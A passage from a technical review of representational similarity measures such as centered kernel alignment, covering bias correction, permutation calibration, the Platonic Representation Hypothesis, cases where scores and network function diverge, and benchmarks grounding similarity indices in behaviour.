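Le Song and co-authors published an estimator of HSIC in 2012 that removes this bias. It sets the diagonals to zero, which gives matrices K̃ and L̃, and then computes

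HSIC = [ ⟨K̃, L̃⟩ + (ΣK̃)(ΣL̃)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(k·l)/(n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

Here ΣK̃ is the sum of all entries of K̃, and k and l are the vectors of row sums of K̃ and L̃. The last two terms in the square brackets redo the centering without comparing any input with itself. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA. For unrelated representations, its score averages about 0, and individual scores can be negative.

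*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* shows how much the correction matters for brain data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared two image classifiers with functional MRI recordings of three people who had viewed pictures from 720 object categories. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the pictures. Raw CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled responses and positive for the correct order in some brain regions, mostly early visual areas. It also reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. For magnetoencephalography recordings, debiased CKA showed no similarity in either order.

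Murphy and colleagues found that shuffled brain responses and random numbers got different raw CKA scores, and suggest that raw CKA responds to a general pattern typical of brain activity. A simpler explanation is that the two have different baselines. The baseline, which is the average of raw CKA over all shuffles, is exactly tr(K)·tr(L) / ((n − 1)‖K‖‖L‖), where tr is the sum of the diagonal. Apart from n, this depends only on how each system spreads its variance over directions. Neighbouring points in the brain respond alike, so brain responses have fewer effective directions than random numbers, and this alone gives them a different baseline.

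### When the units are a sample

A brain recording covers only a small fraction of the neurons in a region. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is then too low. Its denominator compares each network with itself, so it includes comparisons of each recorded unit with itself, and these inflate it. The numerator compares units from different systems and has no such problem. If p₁ and p₂ are now the numbers of recorded units, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective numbers of directions in the full populations, debiased CKA is approximately the true CKA divided by

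√((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/p₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/p₂))

If two systems have identical representations spread evenly over 300 directions, and a researcher records 200 units from each, debiased CKA is about 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues therefore criticise the view that debiasing makes CKA independent of the number of units. Debiasing does this for random matrices only because their true CKA is zero, which stays zero when divided by any factor.

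Their own estimator also leaves out every term in which the same unit occurs twice. They tested it on two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of one monkey, where the true CKA should be 1. The new estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while raw and debiased CKA were much lower. Between two monkeys, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, 0.45 in the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 in the inferior temporal cortex, a late area. These values are a useful reference point for artificial networks, whose layers also match the inferior temporal cortex less well than they match V1, by a similar factor.

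Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, but whether they need this correction still depends on what they want to know. Their question determines whether to treat the units as fixed or as a sample from a larger population, and that choice can reverse the direction of the bias. Xiong and colleagues treat the units of the two unrelated Gaussian matrices above as samples from two unlimited populations. In both populations, each input is similar only to itself, so the similarity matrices are identical and the true CKA is 1. A score of 0.5 with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units is then too low by 0.5. If the units are fixed, the true CKA is 0 and the same score is too high by 0.5. For a question about two particular trained networks, fixed units are the natural choice, and debiased CKA is the appropriate correction.

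### Permutation calibration

Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each similarity index, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a procedure that works for any index with a known maximum. The steps below use 200 shuffles and an index with a maximum of 1.

1. Compute the score s of the two representations.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y so that they no longer correspond to the rows of X, and compute the score again. Do this 200 times.
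3. Sort all 201 scores from lowest to highest. The 191st is the threshold τ.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add 1 and divide by 201. This is the p-value.
5. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

Shuffling leaves the width of each layer and the variances within it unchanged, so the procedure doesn't assume that activations are Gaussian. If the representations are unrelated, the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the inputs are interchangeable, so if they come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos, the shuffling has to preserve the groups. In simulations, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

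The four inputs in the worked example can be ordered in only 24 ways, so we can list every outcome. The table shows the outcomes for the pair of networks with a CKA of 0.9.

| Number of orders | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CKA | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Debiased CKA | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.14 | −0.50 | −0.93 | 0.00 |

The baseline of this pair is 0.53. Debiasing moves the average to zero but does not make the score more reliable. Eight of the 24 possible orders of the four inputs score at least as high as the correct one, so the p-value is 1/3. Even a perfect score would have a p-value of 1/6, so no CKA computed on these inputs could count as evidence of similarity.

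Calibration can also correct for a search over layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each provide 900 chances of a high score, so deeper networks look more similar even if they are unrelated. To correct for this, each shuffle has to repeat the whole search. It applies the same new order of the inputs to all layers of one network and records the highest score, and the threshold is set from these maxima. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum does not solve the problem.

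### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after calibration

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that the representations of neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks grow, even when some process images and others process text. Larger networks tend to be wider and deeper, so raw similarity scores would rise with size even if their representations did not converge.

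*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats the original comparison with calibrated scores. It uses 1,024 images with matching text from Wikipedia and 204 pairs of networks, each with one vision network and one language model. Layer widths range from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. If the variance were equal in all directions, this range of widths alone would move the baseline from 0.16 to 0.89. Each pair's score is the maximum over layers.

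The comparison also includes indices that consider only nearest neighbours. For each input, mutual k-nearest neighbours lists the k closest inputs in each representation, then reports the average fraction that the two lists share. Its baseline is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024 inputs, and does not depend on width.

The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the performance ranking of the language models. The Procrustes figures come from a subset of 48 pairs.

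| Index | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in nearest neighbours is almost unchanged after calibration. The trend in indices that compare all inputs with each other, such as CKA, is much weaker, and the paper concludes that it "largely disappears". That is a little strong for linear CKA, since a correlation of 0.45 is about half the original. The result for debiased CKA supports the conclusion better. Debiasing had already corrected for width, yet a correlation of 0.65 remained until calibration also corrected for the search over layers, so the search probably accounts for much of that remaining correlation.

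After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language networks are still more similar than chance at the 5% level, on both CKA and nearest neighbours. But there is no clear evidence that their overall similarity increases with capability. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are close to each other. A comparison of video networks with language models gave a similar result, although the trend in nearest neighbours appeared only for the larger video networks.

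The paper also argues that networks do not converge on how close those neighbours are. Its evidence is that calibrated CKA scores were about zero with a very narrow Gaussian kernel. This is weak evidence, because such a kernel makes each input similar to almost nothing but itself, so raw scores are close to 1 for any two networks and there is little left to compare. With wider kernels, the similarity was again above chance.

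### A distance with an unbiased estimator

Xiong and colleagues object that a baseline from reshuffled or resampled data does not remove the bias from sampling inputs and units. They prove that no estimator of CKA can completely remove this bias when the units are a sample.

The proof that no estimate of CKA from a finite sample of units can always be unbiased uses a simple family of cases. Every unit in one network follows the same activation pattern. Each unit in the other network follows that pattern with probability q, and otherwise follows a second pattern uncorrelated with the first. The true CKA is q/√(2q² − 2q + 1). A researcher who records N units of the second network learns about q only from how many of them follow the shared pattern. This count has a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimate based on it is a polynomial in q of degree at most N. The true CKA is not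 a polynomial in q, so no estimate can be correct on average over any range of q. "Debiased" CKA is a ratio built from unbiased estimates, but the ratio itself is still somewhat biased.

They therefore study the distance ‖K − L‖ instead, under the name centered kernel distance (CKD). Its square is a sum of three inner products:

CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

Here K and L are averages over units and over pairs of inputs. Each term has an unbiased estimate, which leaves out comparisons of an input or a unit with itself, so CKD² has one too. With ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, the variance of the estimate is at most

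C · (CKD² · ε + ε²)

The constant C depends on how large the activations can get. The rate does not depend on the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary, so complex inputs such as photographs do not require exponentially more data. The estimate also becomes more precise as the two representations become more alike. Since Xiong and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible C, the bound shows how quickly the error shrinks but not how large it is. They recommend estimating the error's size by resampling both inputs and units.

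The bound implies that when the total number of measurements is limited, it is best to balance the number of units and inputs. Recording 10 units from each system on 1,000 inputs gives an ε of 0.201, while recording 100 units on 100 inputs takes the same number of measurements and gives 0.03. Tests on trained image networks and monkey recordings confirmed that balancing the two works best. The variance of CKA did not follow such a regular pattern.

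The tradeoff is that CKD, unlike CKA, has no fixed scale. Doubling all activations in both networks quadruples the distance, even though their similarity hasn't changed. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not claim that CKD is better in general.

### Reading a corrected score

An informal test on six open language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters gives an idea of how large corrected scores are in practice. It compared activations at nine depths on 10,000 text samples. Between models from different families, such as Gemma and Qwen, the highest debiased CKA was about 0.2, and the average over pairs of layers was between 0.05 and 0.11. Two Llama models, the only pair from a single family, reached 0.91 and averaged 0.61. The 0.91 came from their earliest layers, where a shared vocabulary probably explains much of the match. None of 500 shuffles produced scores as high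 as those between families, so those similarities are very unlikely to be due to chance.

We can't judge from a p-value whether a CKA of 0.2 is high. For the linear readouts described earlier, that score means an average squared difference of 1.6 between the two networks' scaled outputs, compared with 2 for unrelated networks. Averaged over random tasks, the networks agree only slightly more than they would by chance, though they could still agree closely on a particular task.

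More data does not answer that question. Suppose each of the four inputs in the worked example represents a type of input, and a researcher records 1,000 inputs of each type. CKA is still 0.9, but the baseline falls from 0.53 to 0.0004, so the calibrated score is also about 0.9 and the similarity is clear. But with an affine stitching layer, the penalty is still 0 points for one task and 25 points for the other.

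## Cases where the score and the network's function come apart

In the four-input example, CKA and the stitching penalty disagree no matter how many inputs a researcher records. Several groups have produced the same disagreement in trained networks. Some changed CKA without changing accuracy, and others found that CKA stayed stable across networks that behave differently. Klabunde and colleagues explain that, as a matter of logic, two networks with different outputs must have different representations at some layer, unless the output layer accounts for the whole difference. But two networks with the same outputs can still have different representations.

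### Lowering CKA without losing accuracy

Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a trained image classifier to itself with a layer that began as the identity map, so the stitched network started as an exact copy of the original. They then trained this layer to keep the cross-entropy low while reducing the CKA between its output and the activations it replaced. CKA fell from 1 to below 0.7 but accuracy hardly changed, even though the later layers were frozen and could not adapt to the altered activations. When the same group stitched separately trained networks of this type, CKA averaged 0.92, so by this measure the network resembled its own altered copy less than it resembled a network trained from different random weights.

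CKA can also fall when training does not penalise it. In ordinary task loss matching between two networks, training started from the least-squares solution, and CKA with the receiver's own activations decreased as the stitched network improved. The regression fit (R²) also decreased, as it had to, because least squares had already found the closest linear fit. Least squares does not maximise CKA, so this does not explain why CKA fell.

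### Moving one class or one image

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived how far CKA falls when some of the inputs move. Take a centered representation, copy it, and shift a fraction ρ of the inputs in the copy by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

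ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √γ

Here m is the mean activation vector of the shifted inputs before the shift, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all activation vectors, and γ is the effective number of directions. The formula holds because a large enough shift dominates the copy's variance. The copy then has in effect one principal direction, and the pattern along it reflects only which inputs were shifted. CKA measures how prominent that pattern was in the original.

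For a single image of typical length among 10,000, with γ = 10, CKA approaches about 0.0003 as the image moves farther away. If the image moves at right angles to the existing activations, CKA falls to 0.5 only at about 74 times the typical activation length. A much smaller shift is enough when a whole class moves. If ten equally large classes form tight, equally spaced clusters, moving one cluster by three times the typical length lowers CKA to 0.62, and CKA approaches 1/3 as the distance grows.

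Davari and colleagues tested CKA on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using the activations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output. They fitted a linear classifier to these activations and then shifted those of one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. The classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both the original and shifted activations, but CKA between the two quickly fell to about zero. Shifting the activations of a single image also brought CKA close to zero, though only at distances they describe as relatively high.

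### Layer maps made to order

Researchers often compute CKA between every pair of layers in a network and display the results as a grid called a CKA map. They use these maps to draw conclusions about architectures, for example that very wide or deep networks have a large block of nearly identical later layers.

Davari and colleagues trained a network to produce whatever CKA map they chose, including pictures. One term in the loss kept the network's outputs close to those of the original network, and another pulled its CKA map towards the target.

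| Target for the CKA map | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% |
| A Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, or a sword | 85.3% to 85.7% |

They also modified wide networks so that their CKA maps resembled a narrow network's, which removed the block of similar layers. Accuracy changed from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times the width, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. The block is therefore not necessary for the accuracy of wide networks, although ordinary training produces it.

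Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar, and found that part of one class had moved far away from everything else. Gradient descent had produced the kind of shift that their theorem describes, even though the loss did not specify how to change the activations.

### Adding useless units

We can calculate how far CKA drops in Bansal and colleagues' example of 1,000 appended noise units by assuming that the original layer has 64 uncorrelated units with variance 1, and that the noise units also have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with all other units.

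1. The covariance matrix between the original layer and the extended layer contains 64 ones and otherwise zeros. The sum of its squared entries is 64.
2. The covariance matrix of the original layer is a 64 × 64 identity matrix, which has length √64 = 8.
3. The covariance matrix of the extended layer is a 1,064 × 1,064 identity matrix, which has length √1,064 ≈ 32.6.

With unlimited inputs, CKA is therefore 64/(8 × 32.6) = √(64/1,064), or about 0.25. With 1,000 inputs, raw CKA would be about 0.34, because a small sample inflates the score. A stitching layer can give the noise units zero weight and pass the other 64 through unchanged, so the penalty is zero.

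The result depends heavily on how strong the noise is, because CKA squares the variances.

| Standard deviation of the noise, relative to the useful units | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the original layer | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A thousand useless units at a quarter of the normal strength barely affect CKA, so the objection matters only if trained networks contain many useless units that vary about as much as the useful ones.

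### High CKA, different behaviour

The opposite failure is a high score for networks that differ in an important way. Csiszárik and colleagues cite an example from *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020), in which Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues trained networks on a series of image tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits rotated by a different angle in each task. In continual learning, the network trains only on the newest task and tends to forget the old ones, whereas in multitask learning it keeps training on all tasks so far. After 20 tasks with rotated digits, average accuracy was 46.3% for plain continual learning and 89.8% for multitask learning.

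Mirzadeh and colleagues used CKA to compare each network's layers with those of a network trained only on the first task. After two tasks and after five, the scores were roughly the same for continual and multitask learning, although only the continual learner had forgotten much. They describe the continual learner as closer to the first-task network in a figure caption but the multitask learner as closer in the text, so the difference was presumably small. They limit the finding to training with few epochs (passes through the data) per task.

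The result from Mirzadeh and colleagues shows that stable CKA does not guarantee stable accuracy, but it does not show that CKA was wrong about the layers compared. Accuracy depends on the whole network. If the early layers keep the information about old tasks and the later layers stop using it correctly, high CKA between the old and new early layers is correct. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not stitch the new early layers into the old later layers, which would test whether the early layers lost information that the old later layers needed or the later layers stopped using it correctly.

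Davari and colleagues found relatively high CKA between the early layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a network trained on random labels, and an untrained network. The filters in these layers looked very different, and probes showed that they were not equally useful. A similar reservation applies here, because different filters can support the same later computation. When Bansal and colleagues tested an untrained sender, the penalty was lower at early layers, and CKA followed the same trend.

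*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* directly changed the internal organisation of networks. It trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, with 20 runs per condition, and gave half of them an extra loss term that made units with the same preferred digit respond alike. The extra term turned units that respond to a mixture of digits into specialists.

| | Ordinary training | With the extra term |
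|---|---|---|
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA with ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Similarity of unit organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on clear images | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Average accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The third row compares how each network's units are arranged when units with similar responses lie close together. CKA did not detect this change, partly because it ignores rotations of the activations by design, and a rotation can turn specialised units into mixed ones. The difference in behaviour was statistically significant when averaged over the three strongest blurs, but not at any single level of blur. The extra term also changed how sharply units responded and how they were connected, so the new organisation may not be the only cause of the lower robustness. CKA fell to 0.936 when the extra term was much stronger.

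In the same paper, recordings from the mouse visual cortex show a larger functional gap. Samples of about 100 neurons had high CKA similarity to the full population, whether they spanned the range of response types or came from a few clusters of similar neurons. But in one visual area, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.80 with the varied sample and 0.20 with the clustered one. Deleting low-variance principal components can also make a probe perform worse while CKA stays high.

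### When similar outputs force similar representations

The experiments above use accuracy or a few other measures of behaviour, so they don't show whether networks whose outputs match more closely must also have matching representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues answer this question in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for the last hidden layer of networks that assign probabilities to labels. These networks include standard image classifiers and language models that predict the next word or word fragment.

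Some networks compute an activation vector f(x) for each input x and have a vector g(y) for each label y. The probability of label y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span all dimensions of the layer, an invertible linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. CCA between their activations is then 1, but CKA can be lower.

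Near-equality is much weaker. Nielsen and colleagues proved this with a construction that is easiest to picture in two dimensions:

1. Place the label vectors around a circle, all with the same length. Place the activations for each label's images around that label's vector.
2. Build a second network with the labels in a different order around the circle, and move the clusters of images along with them.
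3. Lengthen all the label vectors in both networks. Each network becomes more confident in the correct label, and every other label's probability tends to zero.

The outputs of the two networks become nearly identical, while their activations do not change. No linear map converts one order into the other. In a simulation, lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation remained at or below 0.001 throughout. Both networks can also reach an arbitrarily low cross-entropy on data with one correct label per input, so excellent performance does not guarantee similar representations either.

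Nielsen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers whose last hidden layer had only two units. Two of these networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their average CCA correlation was only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters in one network, and between the automobile and horse clusters in the other.

This pair is good evidence that networks with similar performance can have different representations. It is poor evidence about networks with nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, almost as large as their test losses and larger than any value in the simulation. The two-unit layer also forces the ten classes into some order around a circle. A layer with nine or more units can place all ten at equal distances from each other, so they need no order.

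Two networks also have to agree about unlikely labels to guarantee that their representations are similar. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on the logarithms of the probabilities, so it matters whether the networks give a label a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million, even though both are negligible for accuracy. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of representational dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the layer. The bound is informative only if it is below 1. For the CIFAR-10 pair, the distance was about 1.55, so the bound was 6.2, which is too large to guarantee any similarity. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other in both this distance and their representations.

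### The same function in linear networks

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a simpler kind of network, with two layers and no nonlinearity, for which they could describe every optimal solution. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ to give the hidden activations, and the second multiplies those by W₂ to give the output. As in Raghu and co-authors' argument, the second layer can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden activations. The activations can also vary along any direction that W₂ maps to zero without changing the output.

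As a result, the hidden activations can take almost any form. Braun and colleagues found an optimal solution in which the activations formed the shape of an elephant. In a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, they also altered the hidden activations for 1,024 images to resemble a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

They also asked what would make a network use a representation that reflects its task. Good performance on new data does not require one, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, because both depend only on the overall function W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the weights does. Random errors in W₂ do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and random errors in W₁ do more damage when the entries of W₂ are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra loss is proportional to

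‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

plus a constant, where H is the matrix of hidden activations. Suppose a network has to output the patterns u₁ and u₂ from the four-input example. With hidden activations √3·u₁ and u₂, it needs output weights 1/√3 and 1, so the sum is 3 + 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 5.33. Putting the factor √3 on u₂ gives the same sum. These two networks compute the same function, but their CKA is 0.6. The smallest possible sum is 4, with both patterns at strength 1. Every network that reaches this minimum has the same input-by-input similarity matrix, so the CKA between any two of them is 1.

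Under this condition, two networks that compute the same function on the same data have a high CKA. Keeping the weights of both layers small, rather than the hidden activations and the output weights, also leads to a single similarity matrix, but in general a different one. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each with a different kind of minimal solution, and still score below 1. When Braun and colleagues predicted one network's activations from another's, the fit depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function.

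### More features than units

A network may represent more features of its inputs than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions, which interpretability researchers call superposition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that two networks in superposition can have a very low CKA even when they represent exactly the same features.

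Suppose two networks each pack the same n uncorrelated features of equal variance into m units, along random directions. With unlimited inputs, the CKA between them is approximately m/(n + m), so with 1,000 features in 100 units it is about 0.09. This is the formula for the null baseline from the previous section, with features in place of inputs. The baseline was an artefact of too few inputs, but this low score remains with any amount of data, and debiasing does not raise it.

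Compression can even cause two networks with the same features to score lower than two that share only half of their features. By the same approximation, two 50-unit networks that represent the same 1,000 features score 0.05, while two 200-unit networks that each represent 1,000 features but share only half of them score 0.08.

If only a few features are active for any one input, a nonlinear method can recover them from the compressed activations. Liu and colleagues conclude that a low CKA in such cases reflects how the networks encode features, not which features they have. But compression also limits an affine stitching layer. In the example with 100 units, the best linear map explains only about a tenth of the variance in the other network's activations, so low CKA correctly indicates that a simple translation between the networks will lose a lot.

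To test the idea on real networks, Liu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations with a few features from a large set. For most of the layers and pairs of vision networks they compared, the features recovered from one network predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. They interpret this as a sign of superposition. But they trained the autoencoders partly to reconstruct the other network's activations, and gave them twice as many features as the layer had units. That training and the added flexibility might improve the predictions even without superposition.

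### How much these cases count against the indices

Researchers produced most of the dramatic examples deliberately. Ordinary training does not reward a network for making its CKA map match a chosen picture, and Davari and colleagues write that they do not intend to cast doubt on CKA or on earlier work that used it. They advise caution mainly when nobody knows or controls how a network was trained, as with many models that researchers download. Nielsen and colleagues likewise note that training will not necessarily produce a construction just because it exists.

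There are also reasons to expect ordinary training to avoid the worst cases. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages strong units that no later layer uses. Braun and colleagues point to evidence that gradient descent favours solutions with small weights even without such a penalty. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA matched corresponding layers across separately trained networks where older indices failed, which would be unlikely if representations varied as freely as the theory allows.

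Some failures also occur in ordinary networks, outside artificial examples. Thao Nguyen and co-authors traced the block of similar layers in large networks to a few images with unusually large influence, so CKA's sensitivity to outliers affects normal CKA maps too. Bansal and colleagues report CKA values as low as 0 between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, although stitching them together lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. A low CKA between two ordinary networks therefore does not by itself show that they work differently.

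The other defence is that the arrangement of the activations can matter even when two networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues took networks trained on handwritten digits and changed their hidden layers without changing their outputs, for example by rescaling units or adding unused ones. The changed networks were as accurate as the originals, but their accuracy fell faster when noise was added to the weights. An affine stitching layer can undo the rescaling and discard the unused units, so the stitching penalty between the two versions is zero. The penalty therefore omits information about the activations that a researcher needs to know how well a network will tolerate errors in its weights.

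## Benchmarks that test similarity scores against known differences

Constructed counterexamples prove that an index can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary networks. To find out, researchers collect many representations they already know something about and check whether the index's scores match what they know. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of getting this ground truth. In grounding by design, the experimenter builds groups of representations that should be similar within a group and different across groups. In grounding by prediction, the experimenter measures how differently two networks behave, for example in accuracy, and expects lower similarity scores for pairs that behave differently.

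A test by design is only as reliable as the assumption that the groups differ internally. A test by behaviour doesn't rely on this assumption, but a difference in behaviour may come from the final classifier rather than the representation.

### Identifying the corresponding layer

The best-known test whose correct answer is known by design is the one Kornblith and colleagues used to argue for CKA. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they found the layer in another copy with the highest similarity score, and counted the match as correct if the two layers were at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine layers would be right about 11% of the time. They ran the same test on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has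 12 sublayers, and activations can be recorded at four points within each sublayer.

| Index | Correct matches, convolutional networks | Correct matches, transformers (range over the four points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% to 95.6% |
| CKA with a wide Gaussian kernel | 99.3% | 80.8% to 95.8% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% to 83.7% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% | not reported |
| SVCCA, squared correlations | 15.1% | 84.7% to 90.8% |
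| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% to 96.1% |
| CCA, squared correlations | 10.6% | 87.8% to 95.3% |
| SVCCA, plain correlations | 9.9% | 75.9% to 89.5% |
| CCA, plain correlations | 1.4% | 85.3% to 94.9% |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA almost always found the corresponding layer, and no version of CCA did much better than guessing. Linear HSIC lacks CKA's normalisation, so a layer with large activations can score as similar to every other layer.

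CKA's advantage over CCA did not carry over to transformers, where every index did far better than the 8% expected from guessing and most versions of CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. Layer width is a likely reason. The CCA score of two unrelated layers rises with their width relative to the number of inputs. The convolutional layers differ in width, so a wide layer can score higher than the correct match. The transformer layers all have the same width, and Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens, far more than a layer has units.

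The test uses only the order of the scores, so an index that gave the correct layer 0.51 and every other layer 0.50 would get full marks. A measure also doesn't have to pass to be useful. Stitching is useful even though it does badly on this test.

### Deleting principal components from BERT

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, wanted an index that responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. They started with two simple checks on BERT base, a transformer language model with 12 layers of 768 units.

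For the first check, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They then trained a linear probe on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe's accuracy was 80% on the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detected when an index put the reduced layer farther from the full one than the average distance between networks that differ only in their random seed. The seed is the number that determines a network's starting weights and other random choices in training.

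| Index | Components deleted before the distance exceeds that of a new seed | Components left | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |

By the time CKA registers more than a change of seed, the probe has lost 17 of the 30 points that separated it from guessing. The cause is the squared variances in CKA's formula. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the CKA between a layer and its reduced version is

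√(Σλᵢ² over the directions kept / Σλᵢ² over all directions)

For Procrustes, the corresponding formula uses λᵢ instead of λᵢ². In the earlier example of a layer with one direction of variance 20 and fifty of variance 1, deleting all fifty weak directions leaves CKA at 0.94 but raises the squared Procrustes distance to 0.93, almost half of its maximum of 2.

PWCCA did best on this check but failed the other one, in which Ding and colleagues compared layers across two BERT models trained with different seeds. PWCCA rated layer 7 of the first model as further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer in its own model. CKA distinguished layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first, and Procrustes distinguished layers that were at least four or five apart. PWCCA's failure here is consistent with its good results on Kornblith and colleagues' transformers, because their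 test compares layers only across networks, and a large distance shared by every cross-network pair doesn't lower the score.

### Rank correlation with behaviour

Both checks rest on the intuition that a new seed is an unimportant change. To replace the intuition with measurements, Ding and colleagues proposed a general procedure:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as seed or depth.
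2. Choose a behaviour f that gives each representation a number, such as probe accuracy. Take the representation with the highest value as the reference A.
3. For every representation B in the set, compute the gap in behaviour, |f(A) − f(B)|, and the distance between A and B according to the index.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances.

The reference is the best performer because weak networks that make different mistakes can be far from one another as well as from the good ones. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of values. It is 1 if ranking the representations by the index gives the same order as ranking them by behaviour, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

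The benchmark contains 30,480 comparisons, 3,740 on language models and 26,740 on image classifiers. Some of the language models were fine-tuned (trained further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Ding and colleagues tested these on sentence pairs unlike the training data, such as HANS pairs that share words even though the second sentence does not follow from the first. There are no PWCCA results for the image classifiers because their layers had more units than there were inputs.

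| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
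| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

The last row follows the paper's detailed results, because its summary table prints two of those four correlations in the wrong columns.

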